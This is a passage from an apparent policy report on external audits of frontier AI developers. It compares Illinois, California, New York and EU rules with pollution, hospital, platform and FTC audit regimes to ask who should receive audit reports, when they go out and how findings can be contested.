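Some developers may worry more about the audit report than about the fine. Cooley warns clients that audit reports could become "roadmaps for regulators" and evidence in lawsuits, and advises them to review the role of legal privilege, which can keep communications with lawyers out of court. Lawyers are already thinking about what an audit should leave in writing, which is the candour problem in practice. Levi and colleagues suggest a trial audit before the legally required one. A trial could help developers fix problems early, as a consultative food audit can, but SB 315 lacks the food rule's duty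 to warn the regulator if the trial uncovers a serious danger.

### The clauses that California and New York dropped

California's legislature passed *Senate Bill No. 1047* in 2024. The bill would have required developers to publish a redacted audit report and send the redacted copy to the Attorney General, with no deadline for either. The Attorney General could then have obtained the unredacted report on request. This is the stronger form of on-request access, since officials would have known from the redacted copy that a report existed and roughly what it covered.

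The bill also prohibited auditors from knowingly making a material misrepresentation. Auditors who broke the audit rules deliberately or recklessly faced civil penalties of up to a total of $10 million for related violations. The bill's whistleblower rules defined "employee" to include contractors involved in assessing the risk of critical harm, so an outside auditor could have argued that the rules protected a disclosure to the Attorney General.

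Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. In his veto message, as the Assembly committee quotes it, he objected that the bill covered only the most expensive models and applied strict standards whether or not a system was used in a risky setting. The veto is therefore weak evidence about whether the audit clauses were sound.

California's next bill was SB 53. In July 2025 its author agreed to add yearly audits, starting in 2030 to give the new AI auditing industry time to grow. The audits were removed before the end of the summer. A later analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53*, lists their removal among several changes made "to address opposition concerns". The committee's July analysis had called the inclusion of audits arguably the most significant difference between New York's RAISE Act and SB 53, but the RAISE Act lost its audits too. Neither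 state's law now requires them, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

In May 2026, four days after the first Illinois amendment, New York senator Andrew Gounardes introduced a bill to bring them back. Unlike the Illinois law, the New York State Senate's *S. 10373* (2026) would have the auditor, which it calls a third-party verifier, write the public summary. The auditor would publish the summary within 60 days of completing its report, and the developer would have 15 more days to link to it. The summary could not reveal trade secrets or endanger security. The Attorney General and the state office that administers the RAISE Act could inspect the unredacted report on request.

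The auditor would also check whether the developer's redactions in its published safety documents were lawful, and report whether anything the developer had told the public or the government about catastrophic risk was inconsistent with the audit. If a developer published a misleading account of its safety, someone who had seen the evidence would then contradict it. From 2029, developers could hire only state-accredited auditors, and the state could revoke that accreditation, so a dishonest auditor would risk losing this work.

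The main measures compare as follows.

| Measure | Who holds the full report first | What the state can read | What the public can read | Formal right of reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047, vetoed | Developer | Redacted copy; full report on request | Redacted report | None |
| Illinois SB 315, draft of 11 May 2026 | Developer | Redacted copy; on request, all but what federal law requires the developer to remove | Redacted report | None |
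| Illinois SB 315, as enacted | Developer | Redacted copy within 30 days; on request, access with redactions | Summary and redacted report within 30 days | None |
| New York S. 10373, as introduced | Developer | Full report, to inspect on request | Auditor's summary within 60 days | None |

None of the four laws and proposals has the auditor send the report to the state, and none sets a period for correcting factual errors. The legislators argued about how much of the report officials could read, and seem to have assumed that the developer would read it first. The American food rule and the German banking rule, by contrast, both have the auditor deliver its report directly to the regulator.

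### What happens to a report once the state holds it

Public-records laws let people request documents that American state agencies hold. If an agency held a full audit report and no exemption applied, anyone could request it, including competitors seeking the developer's secrets and criminals seeking ways to defeat its safeguards. Developers therefore have a legitimate reason to keep reports out of government files, though they may have other reasons too.

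Lawmakers can exempt the audit report from public-records requests. SB 1047 exempted any audit report that reached the Attorney General, and the New York bill would do the same. SB 53, as the California Legislature passed it, does not require audits, so its exemptions instead cover reports of safety incidents, developers' assessments of the risks of using their models internally, and employees' whistleblower reports.

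Illinois's freedom-of-information law now exempts any unredacted audit report held by the two state offices, along with the auditor's notes and working papers, but no clause requires anyone to give the state those documents. The amendment that spelled out this exemption also removed the state's right to a nearly complete report. The state might still obtain a full report if a developer volunteered it, or if the Attorney General sued and a court ordered the developer to hand it over.

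The exemption undermines the best argument for redacting the state's copy. If nobody can use a records request to get the full report, the developer's trade secrets are at much less risk in the Attorney General's office. The report could still be leaked or stolen, which no exemption can prevent. The Act requires officials to restrict access to developers' reports on the internal use of their models to staff who need to know about them, but it has no such rule for audit reports.

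The exemptions also appear to contain a drafting error. The Act exempts employees' reports "made under Section 30", but its whistleblower rules are in section 20, and section 30 covers how the Act relates to other laws. A developer's employee who wanted to tell the state that managers had pressured the auditor might reasonably worry about whether the report would stay confidential. The legislature could fix this with a one-word amendment.

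New York's bill suggests another solution, since it lets officials "inspect" the report and does not require the developer to send it. If officials read it on the developer's premises and took no copy, there would be little for a member of the public to request or a hacker to steal. But without a copy, officials can't easily compare this year's report with last year's, or ask an outside expert about a passage they don't understand.

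The two methods work better together. The state could keep every finding and figure in a confidential file, while the developer kept the few passages that would help an attacker and let officials inspect them on site. In the invented case, officials would have the sentence "The safeguard failed in 8 of 100 trials" on file and could visit the developer to read the eight prompts. They could then judge whether the developer had removed too much.

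### European Union: the regulator runs the examination

Article 92 of the EU's AI Act of 2024 allows the European Commission's AI Office to evaluate general-purpose AI models itself. The office may do so to check compliance with the law when the provider's documents are not enough, or to investigate risks that could affect the whole Union. The Commission can demand access to the model, including its source code, and can appoint independent experts to do the evaluation.

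Those experts act for the Commission, so the regulator is the client and the developer can't withhold the report or threaten to hire someone else next year. This removes the collusion problem that comes from the developer paying the auditor. But examinations happen only when the Commission decides to begin one, whereas Illinois developers must have an audit every year.

Article 94 gives the developer the procedural rights in the EU's general rules on product safety. An authority must normally give a company at least ten working days to present its case before taking a measure against it. If the danger is too urgent to wait, the authority may act first, but it must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review the measure. The Commission must also share its preliminary findings with the developer before fining it.

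These rights concern the decision, and they don't entitle the developer to read the experts' report before the Commission does. English judges took a similar position in the Pergamon litigation, which suggests that a developer can have a fair hearing without controlling how the report reaches the regulator. Ten working days is usually 14 calendar days, which is about the longest worthwhile wait in the illustrative calculation. The exception for urgent cases matters more than the exact number of days, because it lets the regulator act immediately when waiting would do the most harm.

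The AI Act does not base supervision of these models on audits by private firms, so it does not directly settle who should receive audit reports in a system like that of Illinois. The EU does rely on outside auditors elsewhere, including for very large online platforms under its Digital Services Act.

### Federal action in the United States

A federal law could change who receives the Illinois reports. SB 315 lets a developer comply by meeting a federal standard that the state agency has designated. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that Illinois, unlike California and New York, requires the federal standard to include third-party audits at least as rigorous as those in its own law. Under the Act, the federal standard need not require developers to send incident reports to Illinois. The Act does not specify whether the same is true of audit reports, so a federal law that sent them only to a federal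 agency might qualify, and Illinois officials could lose even their redacted copy.

The "Great American AI Act" is a bipartisan discussion draft from two members of Congress. According to DLA Piper, it would have the federal government license and oversee "independent verification organizations", which large developers would hire to perform audits. A Virginia law, SB 384, requires state officials to study a similar system. Licensing alone would not ensure that the regulator receives the report, because a licensed auditor who answers only to its client could still withhold a finding from everyone else.

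The federal government might also challenge the Illinois law. The law firm Wilson Sonsini considers it more vulnerable than the California and New York laws because it requires a yearly audit, but says it is far from clear that a challenge will come.

The first audits under a public commitment should start before any of these laws apply. The six AI companies that signed the White House accord agreed to hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026, a year before the Illinois duty begins. Much will depend on their contracts with those auditors. A company could show good faith by publishing the clauses on comments, redaction and contact with the government before the audit begins. Outsiders could then take those terms into account when they judge the report.

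### What the wider proposals would add

*Frontier AI Auditing*, the January 2026 report by Brundage and colleagues, proposes rules for the period between the end of testing and the signing of the audit report, which the American bills do not cover. It calls for scheduled factual-accuracy checks and a record of how the auditor dealt with each objection. If Illinois required both, a developer could not delay the final report indefinitely, and an honest company would be guaranteed a chance to produce the server logs showing that three of the trials were invalid. The proposal is less firm about the regulator, which would receive the full report only "in some cases". A legislature that adopted it would still have to define those cases, and the most useful definition would include any finding serious enough that the developer might want to keep it quiet.

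*Outsider Oversight* proposed in 2022 that every audit report go in a register. Illinois has the beginnings of one, because its state agency must publish a list of the large developers that have filed their yearly disclosure statements. Anyone can compare the list with the companies' websites and notice a missing report. A full register would also preserve reports that a company removed from its site, and would make it easier to see whether an auditor found fault with one client and never with another. Because the Illinois reports are redacted, however, a register of them would be better evidence that an audit took place than of what the auditor found.

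## Experiments and statistics on independence, comment and correction

The Illinois law on AI audits lets a developer choose and pay its own auditor. In the Indian state of Gujarat, clients also normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their smoke and waste water. A field experiment there tested what happens when someone else chooses and pays the auditor.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

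Since 1996 Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures pollution and submits a report to the plant and the state pollution regulator. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year study, conducted with the regulator, of 473 plants in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions. The researchers randomly chose 233 plants for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one.

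The new system made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900), when plants under the old system paid about 24,000 on average.
- Engineers from independent colleges rechecked a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning the plant.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

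These changes affected almost every term in the condition for honest reporting, R + p · F ≥ k · B. A plant could no longer offer next year's contract as a reward, which lowered k. Rechecks raised p, the chance that someone would discover a false reading. Better pay raised F because a dishonest auditor had more to lose. The accuracy bonus raised R.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93 per cent of plants met the legal limit for particulates, a common air pollutant, and that 73 per cent were just under it, at 75 to 100 per cent of the limit. Rechecks found only 19 per cent of plants in that range and 59 per cent over the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29 per cent of readings as within the limit. Some auditors probably took no measurements, since the usual fee was less than the cost of collecting and analysing the samples.

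The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent, to roughly 5 per cent of readings. Some firms worked under both systems at once and reported compliance less often at the plants in the new one, so the reduction can't be due to better auditors joining the new system.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system (a standard deviation is a measure of how widely readings vary). The reduction was mostly in water pollution and almost entirely at the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed.

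The way the regulator penalised plants probably explains this pattern. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities more than 70 per cent of the time when a plant exceeded the limit tenfold, but less than 10 per cent of the time when a plant exceeded it by less than 50 per cent. Honest reports therefore changed behaviour mainly where plants risked a serious penalty. The Illinois law provides only for fines that are small for a large developer, so more honest audits might change behaviour less there.

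The estimated fall in pollution depends partly on a few very dirty plants under the old system, and capping the most extreme 1 per cent of readings reduces it to 0.11 standard deviations. The experiment lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the engineers who did the rechecks might eventually collude with the auditors.

Because the researchers introduced the changes as a package, they could not measure the effect of each one separately. Reported pollution rose by 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus mattered. But every auditor in the new system became eligible for it at the same time, so there was no randomized comparison.

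The experiment did not test who should receive the report, because auditors under both systems were supposed to submit it to the plant and the regulator. Under the old system, the reports that arrived were full of false readings, so sending a report to both is not enough to keep an auditor honest if the audited firm chooses and pays the auditor. It may still help, since the old system might have been even worse if only the plants had received the reports.

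Each year, the regulator received no audit report from between 26 and 36 per cent of the plants in each group. Some had closed or disputed that they needed an audit, but others risked a penalty. Duflo and colleagues found signs that especially dirty plants under the old system were among those that did not submit. This strengthens the case for a register of AI audits, which would make a missing report easy to notice.

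### What an AI regulator could copy

Rechecks would suit some AI audits well. In the invented case from earlier sections, a second team could make 20 new attempts to get past the developer's filter and compare the failure rate it finds with the auditor's. The team would need the same version of the model and the same settings. Because a model's answers vary, a small difference between the two rates would prove nothing. Rechecks are much less useful for "soft" findings, on which two honest auditors could easily disagree.

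A central fund would also be a large change for AI. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards, the documents that developers publish about their models. Developers did 68 per cent of the evaluations themselves, and some of the outside evaluators received money from developers whose models they helped evaluate. These figures may not represent all evaluations, because developers choose which ones their system cards cite. A regulator could still collect a fee from every large developer and assign the auditors itself, if there were enough qualified auditors.

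### What English hospitals challenge in draft reports

The Care Quality Commission (CQC), which regulates health and social care in England, inspects hospitals and care homes and rates them from "inadequate" to "outstanding". Its own staff write the reports, so a hospital cannot keep a finding from the regulator and can only try to change it. This makes the CQC a useful case for studying comment periods.

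Hospitals and care homes have ten working days to check a draft CQC inspection report for factual errors, according to *Easy for CQC inspectors to get the wrong end of the stick*, an article in the care-home trade press. CQC's *Draft judgements and ratings* allows a rating to change if the evidence behind it was inaccurate or incomplete. Under CQC's *How to submit factual accuracy comments*, repairs made since the inspection normally do not affect the final rating. In the invented case, the same rules would let the developer correct the three void trials but not remove the other five failures by installing a better filter the next week.

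Other rules limit how far a provider can challenge a report. A CQC staff member who did not take part in the site visit reviews the comments, and the CQC explains why it has rejected a point. The CQC's *Assessing quality and performance* sets a character limit for comments. Providers can ask for relevant extracts from an inspector's notes but not the full notes, and the CQC won't identify people who reported concerns in confidence.

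Hospitals used the process unevenly, according to figures from about 2015. HSJ, a British magazine for health-service managers, used a freedom-of-information request to get data on a random sample of 20 trusts, the public bodies that run hospitals. One trust made two challenges, while East Kent made 500 to four draft reports. Oxford made 297 and still received a "good" rating.

The number of challenges is a poor measure of how many errors a draft contained. Imperial made 275 challenges and none of its ratings changed, while Buckinghamshire made 39 and three of its ratings changed. The CQC's chief inspector of hospitals said that comments ranged from concerns about evidence to points of grammar and style, and that trusts often repeated a comment for several related reports.

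The CQC changed nine of East Kent's ratings. It raised seven and lowered two from "requires improvement" to "inadequate", and the overall rating stayed at "inadequate". The two downgrades suggest that the CQC re-examined the evidence and didn't simply give way. But a changed rating alone doesn't show whether the inspectors had made a mistake or yielded to pressure.

The most useful figure would be how many challenges the CQC upheld, but it told HSJ that it could not say because it had no accurate way to classify them. An AI regulator could avoid this gap by having auditors record each comment as a correction of fact, a dispute about interpretation or a request for different wording, along with the outcome. After a few years it could estimate how often drafts contain real errors, which would replace one of the guesses in the earlier calculation of how long to wait.

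Later figures suggest that challenges rarely improve ratings. HSJ's *Revealed* counted three National Health Service providers in one year that got a draft rating raised. After publication, a provider can request a review only on the ground that the CQC combined its ratings wrongly. According to the law firm Bevan Brittan, providers made 861 such requests in the year to June 2019, and only 24 led to a higher overall rating. The CQC closed 612 because the provider had no grounds to ask. This low success rate does not show that the reports were accurate, because the review does not re-examine the facts.

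Comment periods can also make a report too favourable even when every correction is right, because companies look for errors that hurt them. In the care-home article, a lawyer describes how a home could raise its overall rating by getting inaccuracies corrected in one weak area, if it has the evidence. A home has no similar reason to point out a mistake in its favour.

Suppose the invented AI auditor records 8 failures in 100 trials. Three of those trials shouldn't count because the filter was off, and the auditor also wrongly recorded three other failures as successes. If the developer reports only the first mistake, the final figure will be 5 of 97, when it should be 8 of 97. To prevent this, the auditor should recheck a sample of favourable results whenever the developer disputes unfavourable ones.

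### How AI companies contest transparency scores

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by researchers at Stanford, scores AI companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators of what they disclose, such as the energy used to train a model. The project aims to encourage developers to share more information, according to *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023). It is not a safety audit, but companies can contest their scores before publication, and the researchers have published figures on the results.

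| Edition | Companies scored | Who gathered the information | Time to contest scores | Average final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | Researchers | Two weeks | 37 |
| May 2024 | 14 | Companies | Several weeks | 58 |
| December 2025 | 13 | Companies for 7, researchers for 6 | One week for a first reply, then further discussion | 41 |

The fall in 2025 partly reflects a harder test. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) kept only 9 of the old indicators unchanged and added 55 new ones. Fewer companies also submitted reports. In 2024, 14 of the 19 companies contacted did so, compared with 7 of 23 in 2025. One company that declined said its team was too busy.

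After seeing their initial 2025 scores, companies clarified, corrected or updated their disclosures on an average of 18.9 indicators, and the average score rose by 9.71 points. AI21 Labs gained the most, 19 points. A few of the score changes came from the researchers applying their criteria more consistently, rather than from the companies' arguments.

A company could also gain a point by disclosing something new, so the difference of nearly ten points does not mean that the initial scores were wrong by that much. Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024), in *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, measured the effect of new disclosures for the whole of the previous edition, including the companies' first reports. Companies released new information on an average of 16.6 indicators, which added 14.2 points to the average score.

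That is a success for an index meant to encourage disclosure. But in a safety audit, the same practice would let a developer improve its filter during the comment period and have the auditor report only the new result. The auditor should give both results with their dates, for example "8 of 100 in March and 1 of 100 after a repair in April". The developer would get credit for the repair, and the regulator would still learn that the developer had been relying on a weak filter.

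The 2025 edition also gives some evidence of how much careful outsiders miss. For the six companies that did not submit reports, the researchers searched public documents and had an AI agent do the same. For each company, the agent found relevant information that the researchers had missed on an average of 13 indicators, and missed information that they had found on an average of 8. Not all of these omissions would have changed a score, but they support the case for letting a company check a draft.

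They also show that the developer need not be the only one to check the draft. A second auditor or an AI agent could look for mistakes before the developer sees it, and would have no reason to look only for mistakes that hurt the developer. People would still have to check the agent's work, since some of what it found for the index was irrelevant. The developer would still have to check facts that outsiders can't see, such as whether a filter was switched on.

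Some disagreements are about judgement rather than fact. In 2025, two researchers independently scored every indicator for every company and disagreed on 138 of 1,300 scores, or about 11 per cent, even though they were working from written criteria. AI auditors have no agreed criteria, so they should expect more disputes.

The index's published reports handle such disputes well because a reader can compare the company's disclosure with the researchers' reasoning and decide who is right. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* prints the company's disclosure on each indicator next to the score and the researchers' reason for it. OpenAI received no point for a general statement that it filtered its data rigorously, because the researchers found no substantive information in it. In the 2024 edition, however, companies also approved the release of their reports, which gave them more power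 than a factual-accuracy check should.

### Whether companies act on what outsiders find

An early test of whether outside findings change products came from facial analysis. As Bommasani and colleagues recount, Buolamwini and Gebru showed that systems from IBM, Microsoft and Megvii performed much worse for some demographic groups than for others. About a year later, Raji and Buolamwini retested these systems and added systems from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered. IBM, Microsoft and Megvii had considerably reduced their gaps, while the gaps for Amazon and Kairos were about as large as those found in the first audit.

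The comparison suggests that the first audit prompted the improvements, since a general advance in the technology should also have helped Amazon and Kairos. But nobody assigned companies to the audit at random, and the first three may have been more willing or able to improve. They also received both notice before publication and bad publicity afterwards, so the study can't show which mattered more, and that is the important question for a law that would give AI developers time to fix problems in private.

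American law uses the threat of publicity to get audit firms to fix problems. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects the firms, keeps its criticisms of a firm's quality controls private if the firm fixes the problems within 12 months. Counting the published criticisms can't show how well the threat works, because the board publishes only those that a firm failed to address in time. Counting the problems fixed in private can't show it either, because some firms would have fixed them anyway. A better test would compare the change in a firm's audit quality after an inspection with the change over the same period at similar firms that the board had not yet inspected.

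The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, provides the broadest evidence on how frontier AI developers respond to evaluations. It covers 449 evaluation reports, dated March 2023 to August 2026, from government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations. The researchers identified 1,120 findings, of which 211 were adverse results about a named model or developer that might pose a credible safety hazard under developers' own safety frameworks.

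Of these, 179 met the researchers' criteria for significant risk. The researchers looked for a specific and proportionate public response that the company had explicitly linked to the finding, such as a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and found none for 154 of the 179 (86 per cent). They found some effect on government policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one case involved binding action.

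The 86 per cent figure measures public accountability better than it measures repairs. A developer might fix a filter without announcing it, or announce the fix without crediting the evaluator, and the finding would still count as having no response. Some silence may be sensible, because describing a repair in detail can help attackers look for a way around it. But if the developer says nothing, a regulator that relies on public information cannot tell whether the problem was fixed.

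The sample also leaves out any finding that was never published, including any in a report that a developer vetoed and any that a developer persuaded the evaluator to drop. The published findings may be the ones developers objected to least, or the ones from evaluators who didn't need the developer's permission to publish.

A simple reporting duty would improve this evidence. Within a fixed period, the developer could tell the regulator whether it accepted each serious finding, what it had changed and who had checked the change. The regulator could then publish the totals without describing any safeguard. It could also compare findings the developer received in advance with those it first saw on publication. This comparison would be unfair if evaluators gave more notice of the most dangerous findings, as they may.

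### How to test the order of disclosure

None of these studies randomly assigned some audit reports to go to the developer first and others to go to the developer and the regulator at the same time. The Gujarat experiment changed who chose, paid and checked the auditor. The figures on hospitals and transparency scores describe what happened after companies saw a draft, with no comparison group that didn't see one. They can't show whether simultaneous disclosure would stop an auditor from dropping a true finding.

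A trial could test this directly. Auditors would file their provisional findings with an independent body before anyone else read them, and a random draw would then decide each report's route. Researchers would count the findings dropped under each route, and independent experts who did not know the route would judge whether each dropped finding was true.

A trial comparing the two routes would need many findings. Suppose 10 per cent of true findings disappear when the developer reads the report first, and 5 per cent when both receive it together. By the standard formula, the trial would need about 430 true findings on each route to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. If the rates were 2 and 1 per cent, it would need about 2,300 on each. The Belfer Center's researchers found only 211 adverse findings in three and a half years of published evaluations. A trial with real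 audits could therefore easily miss an effect large enough to matter, since in the earlier illustrative calculation a suppression rate of 1.3 per cent was enough to make a comment period not worth having.

Researchers could run a cheaper experiment by planting flaws in a model and hiring many small teams to audit copies of it. They could tell half the teams that the client would read the report first, then record which flaws each team left out. The client would need to suggest that more work might follow, as real clients do. The experiment would involve less money and pressure than a real audit, so it would probably understate how often auditors yield to clients.

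## Algorithm audits already required by law or court order

A European law, two American settlements and a New York City law already require some technology companies to pay outsiders to check their algorithms or privacy practices. These schemes route the findings differently, and they have run long enough to show how companies respond to criticism. They also differ in many other ways, so they show what happens under each rule better than they show why.

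### The Digital Services Act: a reply within a month

The strictest rules in the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) apply to platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, as Google (2025) explains in a reply to its auditor. Each must hire an independent auditor at least once a year. The auditor checks whether the company meets duties that range from publishing content moderation statistics to assessing and reducing "systemic risks", such as harm to fundamental rights or public health.

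The auditor gives the report to the platform. Under Prighter's *Article 37 Independent audit*, the report must give an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". Any opinion other than "positive" must come with recommendations and a timetable. The platform then has one month to write an "audit implementation report" on what it will do. It may refuse a recommendation if it explains why and describes any other steps it has taken to fix the problem.

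According to Prighter's *Article 42 Transparency reporting obligations*, the platform must then send the audit report and its reply to the European Commission and to the regulator in its EU home country "without undue delay", and publish both within three months of receiving the audit report. It may remove confidential or dangerous material from the public version, but the authorities still get the complete text and the reasons for the removals. Under Illinois's SB 315, by contrast, an AI developer can redact the state's copy too.

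The European Commission's *Q&A on risk assessment reports, audit reports and audit implementation reports* applies the duty of prompt delivery to the audit report itself, so a platform should not hold the report back while it writes its reply. But "without undue delay" sets no fixed deadline, and a platform could probably take an extra week or two. The Commission also expects a specific justification for each redaction and warns that an unjustified one may break the law.

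The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) adds detailed rules for the audit. The auditor must write the report "without interference from the audited provider". The contract between the auditor and the provider must include a procedure for settling disputes. The auditor must attach this contract to the report and disclose any changes to it or to the planned methods. This makes it harder for a company to negotiate a narrower audit unnoticed, which simultaneous disclosure alone does not prevent. The auditor must also record a breach that lasted for only part of the year, so a platform can't erase a finding by fixing the problem before the audit ends.

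A weaker part of the regulation bases the audit criteria on benchmarks that the platform supplies. The auditor may criticise a benchmark, but if the platform meets it, the criticism does not require a conclusion worse than "positive with comments".

In the invented case from earlier sections, the developer would read "8 of 100" first and could argue in its reply that three trials were void. The authorities would have the report and the reply within weeks. But the regulation provides no formal check of a draft, so unless the auditor caught the mistake informally, the published report would keep the wrong figure and the correction would appear in a separate document.

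### How X answered a negative finding

The most critical first-round audit was of the social network X. *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) describes the audit, which FTI Consulting carried out. FTI examined a policy called "Freedom of Speech, Not Reach", under which X leaves more borderline posts up but shows them to fewer people. X had treated the policy only as a way to reduce risk. FTI thought X should also have considered whether leaving the posts up created risk. It found other gaps, including in how X assessed its recommendation algorithm, and concluded that X had broken its duties to assess and reduce systemic risks.

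X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on these duties. It argued in its written reply that the Commission was already investigating the company, that the rules were unclear and that the Commission might disagree with FTI. This is a reasonable argument against an expensive redesign, but a weak one against analysing an existing policy more fully.

X then replaced FTI with BDO. BDO belongs to an industry group that advises auditors in many cases to withhold a conclusion on a duty that the Commission is investigating, partly because the Commission may have evidence the auditors haven't seen. BDO followed that advice, so X's second audit had no conclusion on the duties under investigation.

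The Commission opened its investigation in December 2023, before the audit. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million for breaching transparency duties, but it had still not decided whether X had broken its duties on systemic risk, more than 15 months after the date on X's *Independent Audit* (2024). The DSA's audit articles don't require the Commission to respond when a platform refuses a recommendation. An AI law could set a deadline for the regulator to accept or reject such a refusal, at least for serious findings.

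Albert sees X's change of auditor as a sign that platforms can replace an inconvenient one. But almost all of the first 19 audits contained at least one negative conclusion, and only X and AliExpress had changed auditors by the second round, so auditors seem to lose few clients over ordinary criticism. FTI's criticism was unusual because it concerned duties under active investigation, where X had more to lose. This fits Tirole's model, in which pressure is greatest over the most serious findings, though one case is weak support and X may have had other reasons to switch.

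### What two rounds of audits found

Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* reports that 18 of the 19 services audited in 2024 received at least one negative conclusion, with Wikipedia the exception. In 2025 the law covered 23 services, of which 21 had published reports by early December. Nineteen of those reports gave a negative overall opinion, Snapchat's was positive with comments, and Stripchat's was fully positive. On the same timetable, most third-round reports should appear by early December 2026.

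These totals are a poor measure of whether platforms are improving, because a single negative conclusion makes the whole opinion negative. A platform that fixed nine of ten failings would still get a negative opinion. KPMG (2026) compared the results in more detail and found steady improvement, with continuing problems in content moderation and transparency reporting. KPMG audits several of these platforms itself, so it has an interest in the audits appearing to work.

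According to Albert, X was the only platform in the first round of audits to receive a negative conclusion on systemic risk. Most auditors checked whether a platform had a documented process for assessing risks but avoided judging how well it had assessed them. AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok received no conclusion on some systemic-risk duties because the European Commission was investigating them. An AI law could avoid this gap by requiring auditors to report their evidence and a provisional view even when the regulator has opened a case.

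The reports have had some use outside enforcement. Scott (2025), in *Assessing What an EU Report Says About Systemic Risks*, describes how the Commission and national regulators searched the first round of audits and risk assessments for risks that recur across platforms. They could do this because every platform, unlike a company under section 10A, has to submit its reports even if it has fixed the problems.

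### Meta's housing advertisements: a reviewer who reports to both sides

In 2022 the US government accused Meta of breaking housing discrimination law in how it showed housing advertisements to different groups of people. Meta denied wrongdoing but agreed to build a system to reduce the differences between groups and to pay an outside reviewer to check the results. The Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement* (2022) is a rare example of simultaneous disclosure.

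Every four months, Meta sends a compliance report to the reviewer and the government. The reviewer checks it and returns it to both, either confirming that Meta met its targets or explaining in detail why it can't. Meta can label information confidential, but the reviewer can still share it with the government. If Meta misses a target, it must send the reviewer and the government an explanation and a plan to fix the problem.

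Meta has to keep a set share of its housing advertisements within each of two limits on "variance", 10 per cent and 5 per cent. If women are 50 per cent of the users who could see an advertisement and 58 per cent of those who do see it, the variance by sex is roughly 8 per cent, which passes the first limit but fails the second. Guidehouse, the consulting firm that serves as reviewer, gives these results in *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) for advertisements shown more than 1,000 times between May and August 2024.

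| Limit | Share of advertisements that had to meet it | Share that did |
|---|---|---|
| Variance by sex of at most 10% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Variance by sex of at most 5% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Variance by estimated race or ethnicity of at most 10% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Variance by estimated race or ethnicity of at most 5% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Guidehouse's figures matched Meta's exactly, but Guidehouse worked from data that Meta had already combined for each advertisement, so the match did not verify the earlier steps. To test those steps, Guidehouse had to create artificial users and run the method on them.

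The report also includes six observations about Meta's method. The first is that Guidehouse found no bias in how Meta chose the samples of users it uses to measure each audience. The other five concern possible distortions in the results. For example, some samples were smaller than they should have been, which could have made the results look too good. Guidehouse estimated the largest error this could have caused and found it smaller than the margin by which Meta had passed. A regulator can check that reasoning instead of relying on an assurance that the problem was minor.

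If Meta refuses to give the reviewer information, the two have ten business days to settle the matter. If they can't, Meta and the government have another 20 business days to try before the dispute goes to court. This process spares the reviewer from having to choose between giving in and resigning, but six weeks could pass before a judge hears about the problem. If the government believes that Meta has broken the agreement, it must allow at least 60 days for talks before going to court.

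The government could also object to Meta's proposed reviewer and suggest its own, and a judge would have decided if the two had not agreed. Meta therefore could not replace a critical reviewer on its own the way X replaced FTI.

By January 2025, the Justice Department's web page on the case listed five public reviewer reports. Guidehouse confirmed compliance in at least four of them, so there is little evidence of how the arrangement would handle a failure. The oversight was due to end on 27 June 2026 (Khan and Levin, 2022).

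An AI regulator could easily copy the route, but setting the targets would be harder. Meta and the government spent about half a year negotiating theirs, and the settlement would have lapsed if they had not agreed. Still, a similar target for the invented filter, such as no more than 2 failures in 100 attempts of a defined kind, would prevent much of the argument over what counts as a failure.

### Federal Trade Commission assessors

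The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, often settles privacy cases by making a company hire an outside assessor. Facebook agreed to such an order in 2012. In 2019 the government accused it of breaking that order, and Facebook accepted a $5 billion penalty and stricter terms, which took effect in April 2020.

The FTC's *Order Modifying Prior Decision and Order* (2020) changed who hears the findings inside Facebook. It required the company to create a board committee of independent directors, which meets the assessor at least every quarter, partly without managers present. Managers would therefore find it harder to bury a finding.

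Under the order, the assessor gives each assessment to Facebook rather than directly to the FTC, and Facebook must send it to the FTC within ten days of its completion. Facebook has no right to redact that copy, and the FTC can check it against the assessor's files. The assessor must keep all relevant documents for five years and hand them over within ten days of a written request, and may not withhold them as confidential or legally privileged. These probably include drafts and the company's comments on them. None of the American AI audit laws and bills discussed earlier gives officials such a clear right to see how a report developed.

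Facebook also can't remove an assessor unless a majority of the independent committee votes for the removal, and the FTC must approve the replacement.

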